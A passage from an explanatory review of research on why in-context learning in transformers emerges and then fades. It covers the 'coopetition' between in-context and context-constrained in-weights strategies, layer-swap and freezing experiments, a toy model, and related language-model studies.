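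Freezing avoids this problem. The researcher puts a layer from one network into another, keeps that layer's weights fixed and trains the other layers, which can adapt to it. If the network then learns a strategy faster than it would from scratch, the frozen layer contains something useful for that strategy.

The third way is to change the data so that only one strategy works. This shows whether a network can learn that strategy without its rival, and how long that takes. All three methods have helped explain why in-context learning sometimes disappears.

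### In-context learning that fades

In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of images and labels for 500,000 steps. In-context learning (ICL) emerged most readily when the data were "bursty", meaning that related items appeared in clusters, as words do in a document. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran the same setup for up to 50 million steps. ICL peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. The fading was surprising because ICL was enough to answer every training question.

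Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning (ICL) was competing with in-weights learning for the network's capacity. In wider networks, ICL reached a higher peak and faded more slowly. Width did not consistently improve ICL when the data allowed no other strategy, so the benefit probably came from reduced competition for capacity. A penalty on large weights kept ICL from fading for as long as they trained. The penalty also worked when applied only to the MLP layers, where earlier research had located stored facts, but not when applied only to the attention layers. These results fit competition, but changing a network's width or penalizing its weights affects much more than one strategy.

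### A strategy between memory and context

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, the follow-up by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, reproduces the fading in a network small enough to analyze in detail. It has two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. The data are images of handwritten characters, in 12,800 classes of 20 images each. Each training sequence consists of two characters, each followed by its label, and then a third character, the query, whose label the network must give. The query always belongs to the same class as one of the first two characters, and each class keeps the same label throughout training. The network can therefore either find the matching character and copy its label or memorize the label of each class.

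The network ended up with a strategy that uses both memory and context, which the researchers call *context-constrained in-weights learning* (CIWL). It has learned which label belongs to the query, but can give that label only if it appears in the sequence. People do something similar when they can't recall a name but recognize it in a list.

Four sets of test questions distinguish the possible strategies. Suppose characters K, M and R had the labels 7, 12 and 31 in training, and the query is K.

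| Test set | Sequence before the query | ICL | CIWL | Pure IWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | K 0, M 1 | 0 | Guess | 7 |
| IWL | M 12, R 31 | Guess | Guess | 7 |
| CIWL | M 7, R 31 | Guess | 7 | 7 |
| Flip | K 12, M 7 | 12 | 7 | 7 |

On every set except IWL, the researchers considered only the two labels in the sequence, so guessing would get 50% right. By the end of training, the network got 98.7% of the CIWL set right. On the IWL set, where it had to choose among all 12,800 labels, it got only 0.08% right, compared with 0.008% for guessing. With only the ICL and IWL sets, the network would have seemed to have lost one strategy without gaining another. This is another example of the missing candidate problem, because nobody had listed CIWL as a strategy beforehand.

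ICL and CIWL coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, or about 85% of the training up to that point. At first the network mostly followed ICL on the Flip set. Later the two strategies were about even, and eventually CIWL determined nearly every answer. A score of 50% on the Flip set could also mean that the network was guessing, but its scores on the ICL and CIWL sets show that both strategies worked during this period. Other random starts changed the timing but not the general shape of the curves.

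### The second layer stays and the first changes its role

In this network, ICL uses an induction circuit. The first layer marks each label with the character before it, so that the second layer can find the label that follows the query's character and copy it. In CIWL, the second-layer heads instead attend to and copy the label that the query had in training, whichever character that label now follows. When the researchers forced a head to attend to one label or the other, its output matched that label almost perfectly.

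The two-layer network relies on its first layer for CIWL, even though a single-layer network can also learn CIWL. Removing the first layer's influence on what the second-layer heads copy lowered accuracy on the CIWL set from 98.7% to 59.3%. Removing its influence on what those heads search through lowered accuracy to 57.5%. An induction circuit needs these same two connections.

The researchers found the reason by swapping layers between checkpoints. They first replaced every checkpoint's second layer, and the weights that turn the output into logits, with the versions from the end of training. Except in the initial flat period, the hybrids behaved much like the original checkpoints, and ICL rose and fell as before. A second layer from a network that had stopped using ICL could therefore still perform ICL when combined with a first layer from earlier in training.

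The reverse experiment combined the first layer and embeddings from one checkpoint with the second layer from each later checkpoint. The hybrids behaved like the checkpoint that supplied the first layer, whether it came from the ICL period or from the transition. The shift from ICL to CIWL is therefore due to the first layer.

During the ICL period, first-layer heads at the position of a label attend to the character before it. Later, they attend to the label itself. The researchers think these heads learn to convert a label into a representation of a typical character with that label. The second layer could then compare the query with the mark on each label throughout training. In "K 12, M 7", the early first layer would mark the 12 as K and the late one would mark the 7 as K. The researchers could not confirm this conversion directly, but it would explain why the swaps worked so well.

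### Learning one strategy with parts from the other

The layer swaps show that the two strategies share a second layer, but not whether sharing helps either one develop. To test this, the researchers created data that only ICL can solve, by assigning labels at random in each sequence. They also created data that only CIWL can solve, in which the correct label appears in the sequence but a matching character doesn't.

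| Starting point | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Only ICL works | The network makes little progress for a long time |
| Second layer frozen from the end of a standard run | Only ICL works | ICL develops quickly |
| Second layer frozen from a CIWL-only run after about 10 to 32 million sequences | Only ICL works | ICL develops |
| Second layer frozen from an earlier or later point in that run | Only ICL works | ICL does not develop |
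| Whole network from early in the CIWL-only run | Both work | ICL appears and then fades |
| Whole network from late in the CIWL-only run | Both work | ICL does not appear |

On the standard data, where either strategy works, ICL developed sooner than when it was the only one that worked. If the two strategies only competed, removing CIWL should have made ICL easier to learn.

The second row on its own is weak evidence that CIWL helps ICL, because the second layer came from a network that had used ICL earlier and might have kept something from that period. The CIWL-only run rules this out, since its data never rewarded ICL. Freezing the early or late second layers left just as few weights to train but did not help, so the benefit does not come simply from having fewer weights to train. The researchers suggest that the late layers had become too specialized for CIWL.

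The last two rows show that CIWL competes with ICL. Once CIWL has fully formed, the network never develops ICL, even on data that would otherwise produce it. ICL emerges only if the second layer is developed enough to be useful and the network has not yet mastered CIWL.

ICL has much less effect on CIWL. When the researchers blocked ICL throughout training by preventing the first-layer heads from attending to the previous position, CIWL developed along nearly the same curve as it had without this intervention. CIWL first helps ICL and later suppresses it, and the researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term borrowed from game theory.

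They also tested whether ICL arose only because a few heads happened to start out close to implementing it. They identified the three first-layer heads responsible for ICL in one run, disabled them and retrained from the same starting weights. ICL still emerged, though slightly later, and it faded more slowly.

### A toy model of the race

To check that these interactions could produce the observed curves, the researchers built a model with four vectors in place of a network. Vector $a$ stands for the first layer's role in ICL, $d$ for its role in CIWL, and $b$ and $c$ for the second-layer parts that both strategies use. Training adjusts the vectors toward target values, marked with asterisks, by reducing the loss

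$$L = \left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means taking every product of one entry from each vector, so a strategy works only if all three of its parts do. The first squared distance is the error of ICL and the second is the error of CIWL. Because the loss multiplies them, reducing either error lowers the product. The constant $\mu$ favors CIWL in the long run, since a perfect CIWL brings the product to zero while a perfect ICL leaves $\mu$ times the error of CIWL. The last term penalizes the network for having $a$ and $d$ at the same time, as when a first-layer head can't attend fully to two places.

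The model is easier to follow with a single number in place of each vector. If all the targets are 1, the loss is

$$L = \left((1-abc)^2+\mu\right)(1-dbc)^2 + \alpha a^2d^2.$$

With $\mu$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.1, the researchers' values, this gives:

| State | $a$ | $d$ | $b$ and $c$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| ICL only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| CIWL only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
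| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Cooperation comes from $b$ and $c$. When $a$ is close to zero, the error of ICL falls at a rate of $2bc$ as $a$ grows. This rate is 0.02 when $b$ and $c are both 0.1, and 2 when they are both 1. A ready-made second layer speeds up ICL for the same reason.

In the simulation, the network learns ICL first because $d$ has 160 entries and the other vectors have only 20, which makes $d$ slower to learn. But training continues to change a network that has learned only ICL. In the version with single numbers, its loss is $\mu(1-d)^2 + \alpha d^2$, which falls as $d$ starts to grow. The penalty then reduces $a$ until only CIWL is left.

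The simulation reproduced the rise and fall of ICL, but this is weak support on its own because the researchers chose the terms and constants with that result in mind. An effect they had not planned is more convincing: the simulated error of CIWL rose briefly when ICL was almost fully learned. When they rechecked the transformer's loss on the CIWL set, they found a similar brief rise.

### Data that make in-context learning last

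The toy model also predicts that ICL will last if $\mu$ is zero. A network that has learned only ICL then has a loss of $\alpha d^2$, so increasing $d$ would not reduce the loss. The log-odds account of transience likewise implies that a strategy can last if its rival does not have a lower loss.

To remove CIWL's advantage, the researchers made the matching drawing in the sequence identical to the query. In the standard data, the two are usually different drawings of the same character and can look quite different. This makes ICL imperfect but doesn't affect CIWL, which links the query to a label that never changes. With identical drawings, ICL appeared and stayed, and the network came to follow it on nearly all the Flip questions.

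This is good evidence for the model, because the prediction came before the experiment and was about a change to the data that keeps both strategies available. However, identical drawings also make ICL easier to learn, so the speed at which it is learned may have contributed to the result, along with its final accuracy. The result also held in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs, but ICL fades so slowly in that model that it had not disappeared in the comparison run either.

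### Competing for parts or for the training signal

Strategies that share no parts can still compete for the training signal, as in the gate model. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, calculated how strong this effect is in a simplified two-layer transformer. Some of its training questions concern common tokens, which usually have a fixed partner that the network can memorize. Others concern rare tokens, which require ICL. If memorization is complete and the vocabulary is large, the training signal for ICL shrinks to a fraction

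$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

of its normal size, where $f_r$ is the proportion of questions about rare tokens and $f_v$ is how often a common token has an unusual partner. If both are 10%, ICL gets 19% of the signal it would get without memorization. If both are zero, it gets none.

That extreme case resembles the bursty character data, where CIWL can answer every training question. The lack of training signal may be enough to explain why ICL never appears once CIWL has fully formed. It does not explain why an existing ICL strategy disappears, because a mechanism that gets no signal would stay as it is unless something else, such as weight decay, weakened it. In the toy model, multiplying the errors deprives ICL of that signal, and a separate penalty, $\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$, removes an existing ICL strategy.

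Musat and colleagues also found that shared parts seem to make rival circuits less exclusive. In a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, an induction circuit can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. The first two circuits can share a previous-token head in layer 1. The researchers varied two of the starting weights and recorded which circuit won. The boundary between starting weights that led to different circuits was gradual for the two that share a head, but sharp between the third circuit and either of the others. They infer that the two circuits sharing a head cooperate, although this experiment did not test that by blocking one of them.

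### Waves that share parts

These results complicate the comparison with the children Siegler studied. The two-layer network's answers fit the overlapping waves pattern well, since ICL rises and falls, CIWL rises later, and the two coexist for millions of sequences. But the curves are not independent, because one strategy could hardly have appeared when it did without components that training was also building for the other.

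The network's internals don't fit discrete replacement either, because half of the ICL circuit still works at the end of training, when ICL no longer determines the answers. The second-layer heads stay the same but become part of a different strategy. Tigges and colleagues found the reverse case, in which different heads take over the same function. Detecting this kind of partial replacement requires tracking both the heads and the answers.

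Gradual reweighting does not describe the change well, because the two mechanisms are not separate circuits. Swapping the first layer between checkpoints is more informative here than ablating the second layer, which would disable both mechanisms. The swap also requires no training.

Children's strategies can also share parts, since children use the same counting skill whether they count from one or from the larger number. But in Siegler's account, an earlier strategy, counting, trains a later one, recall, whereas in the two-layer transformer, the slower strategy that eventually dominates helps the faster one appear first.

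### What language models have and have not shown

The most similar observation in language models comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which compared induction heads with function vector heads. Function vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier, and none changed in the other direction.

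The later mechanism seems to reuse heads that first performed induction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the later mechanism easier to learn, but their evidence is a correlation across eight checkpoints. They leave open what would happen if researchers removed induction heads during training. Some heads may also perform both functions at once rather than switch from one to the other.

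Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to running that test. They trained a billion-parameter language model and excluded from the loss any token that the model could predict by copying from an earlier repetition of the same two-token sequence, which was 32% of tokens. At step 5,000, this model repeated random sequences correctly 13% of the time, compared with 94% for a normally trained model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, also scored 94%, so training on fewer tokens does not explain the drop.

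The new model still learned tasks that require more than copying, such as giving a country's capital after seeing examples of other countries and their capitals. Its final average over 34 tasks was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers excluded the right answer from the examples, the new model did better, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models acquired these abilities at about the same time, and function vector heads still developed.

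This kind of ICL therefore doesn't require strong induction heads. But the experiment doesn't rule out that induction heads help, because weaker ones remained. One head still scored above 80% on the test for induction-like attention, compared with 12 in the normal model. The higher score when the prompt lacks the right answer suggests that copying competes with the other mechanism to determine the answer, since copying can only be wrong in that case. It is less clear whether copying also slowed the other mechanism's development.

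Suppressing a strategy does not always bring out its rival. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models invented word endings, for example "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. After seeing "big one zud = zud-or-um", a model had to write the form for "big many wug". Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". In a model with 360 million weights, the researchers penalized ten attention heads that favored copying until they almost stopped attending to the misleading ending. The model still never wrote the correct form. After training on synthetic documents with definitions of such endings followed by questions about them, the same model wrote the correct form on most prompts.

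By the basic test, copying did not prevent the other strategy from appearing. The model seems to have been unable to build the right form until the new data taught it how. But the suppression was incomplete, since the closest example still influenced the model's answers more than the question did, presumably through other heads.

Language models also provide some evidence that ICL can fade. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports that they first learn to apply in-context patterns to tokens they have never seen, and later lose this ability, which is narrower than the ICL most users rely on. Making the models temporarily forget some of their weights during training let both strategies last, IWL for common tokens and ICL for rare or new ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that ICL in general may last longer in language models because text has a huge number of different items, most of them rare.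 Both properties delayed the fading in their experiments, although ICL never emerged when the distribution was extremely uneven.

Parts of a network can also keep their roles during training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracks retrieval heads, which find relevant information in a long text, while a trained model learns to handle longer texts. Of the 30 strongest heads, 24 were still among the strongest after the first 20 billion tokens, and more than 93% stayed on the list at each later stage. By that point in training, the model was mainly strengthening heads that already had the role.

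It is also uncertain whether ICL and IWL share as much in large models as in the two-layer transformer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three language models with 3 to 4 billion weights learn invented labels for sentences. Heads in the middle layers mark each label with the class of the sentence before it, and later heads match the new sentence to those marks and copy the label. This resembles the two-layer circuit, but uses about twenty heads for the first step and ninety for the second. When the labels were ordinary words that described the classes, the same types of head carried the influence of the examples, but the influence of the words' own meanings came from outside the circuit. In these trained models, the influences of the examples and of word meanings therefore seem more separate than ICL and CIWL. They may still have shared parts earlier in training.

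None of these language-model studies took layers from a model that relied on one strategy, froze them and trained the rest on data that only the other strategy could solve. That experiment would take a lot of compute in a large model, and more than one strategy usually works on ordinary text. Swapping layers between public checkpoints takes much less compute. In Pythia, for example, researchers could restore the heads that changed roles to their weights from before step 16,000 and keep the rest of the final model unchanged. If later layers could still use the induction signal from those heads, copying should improve and performance on more abstract tasks should fall.
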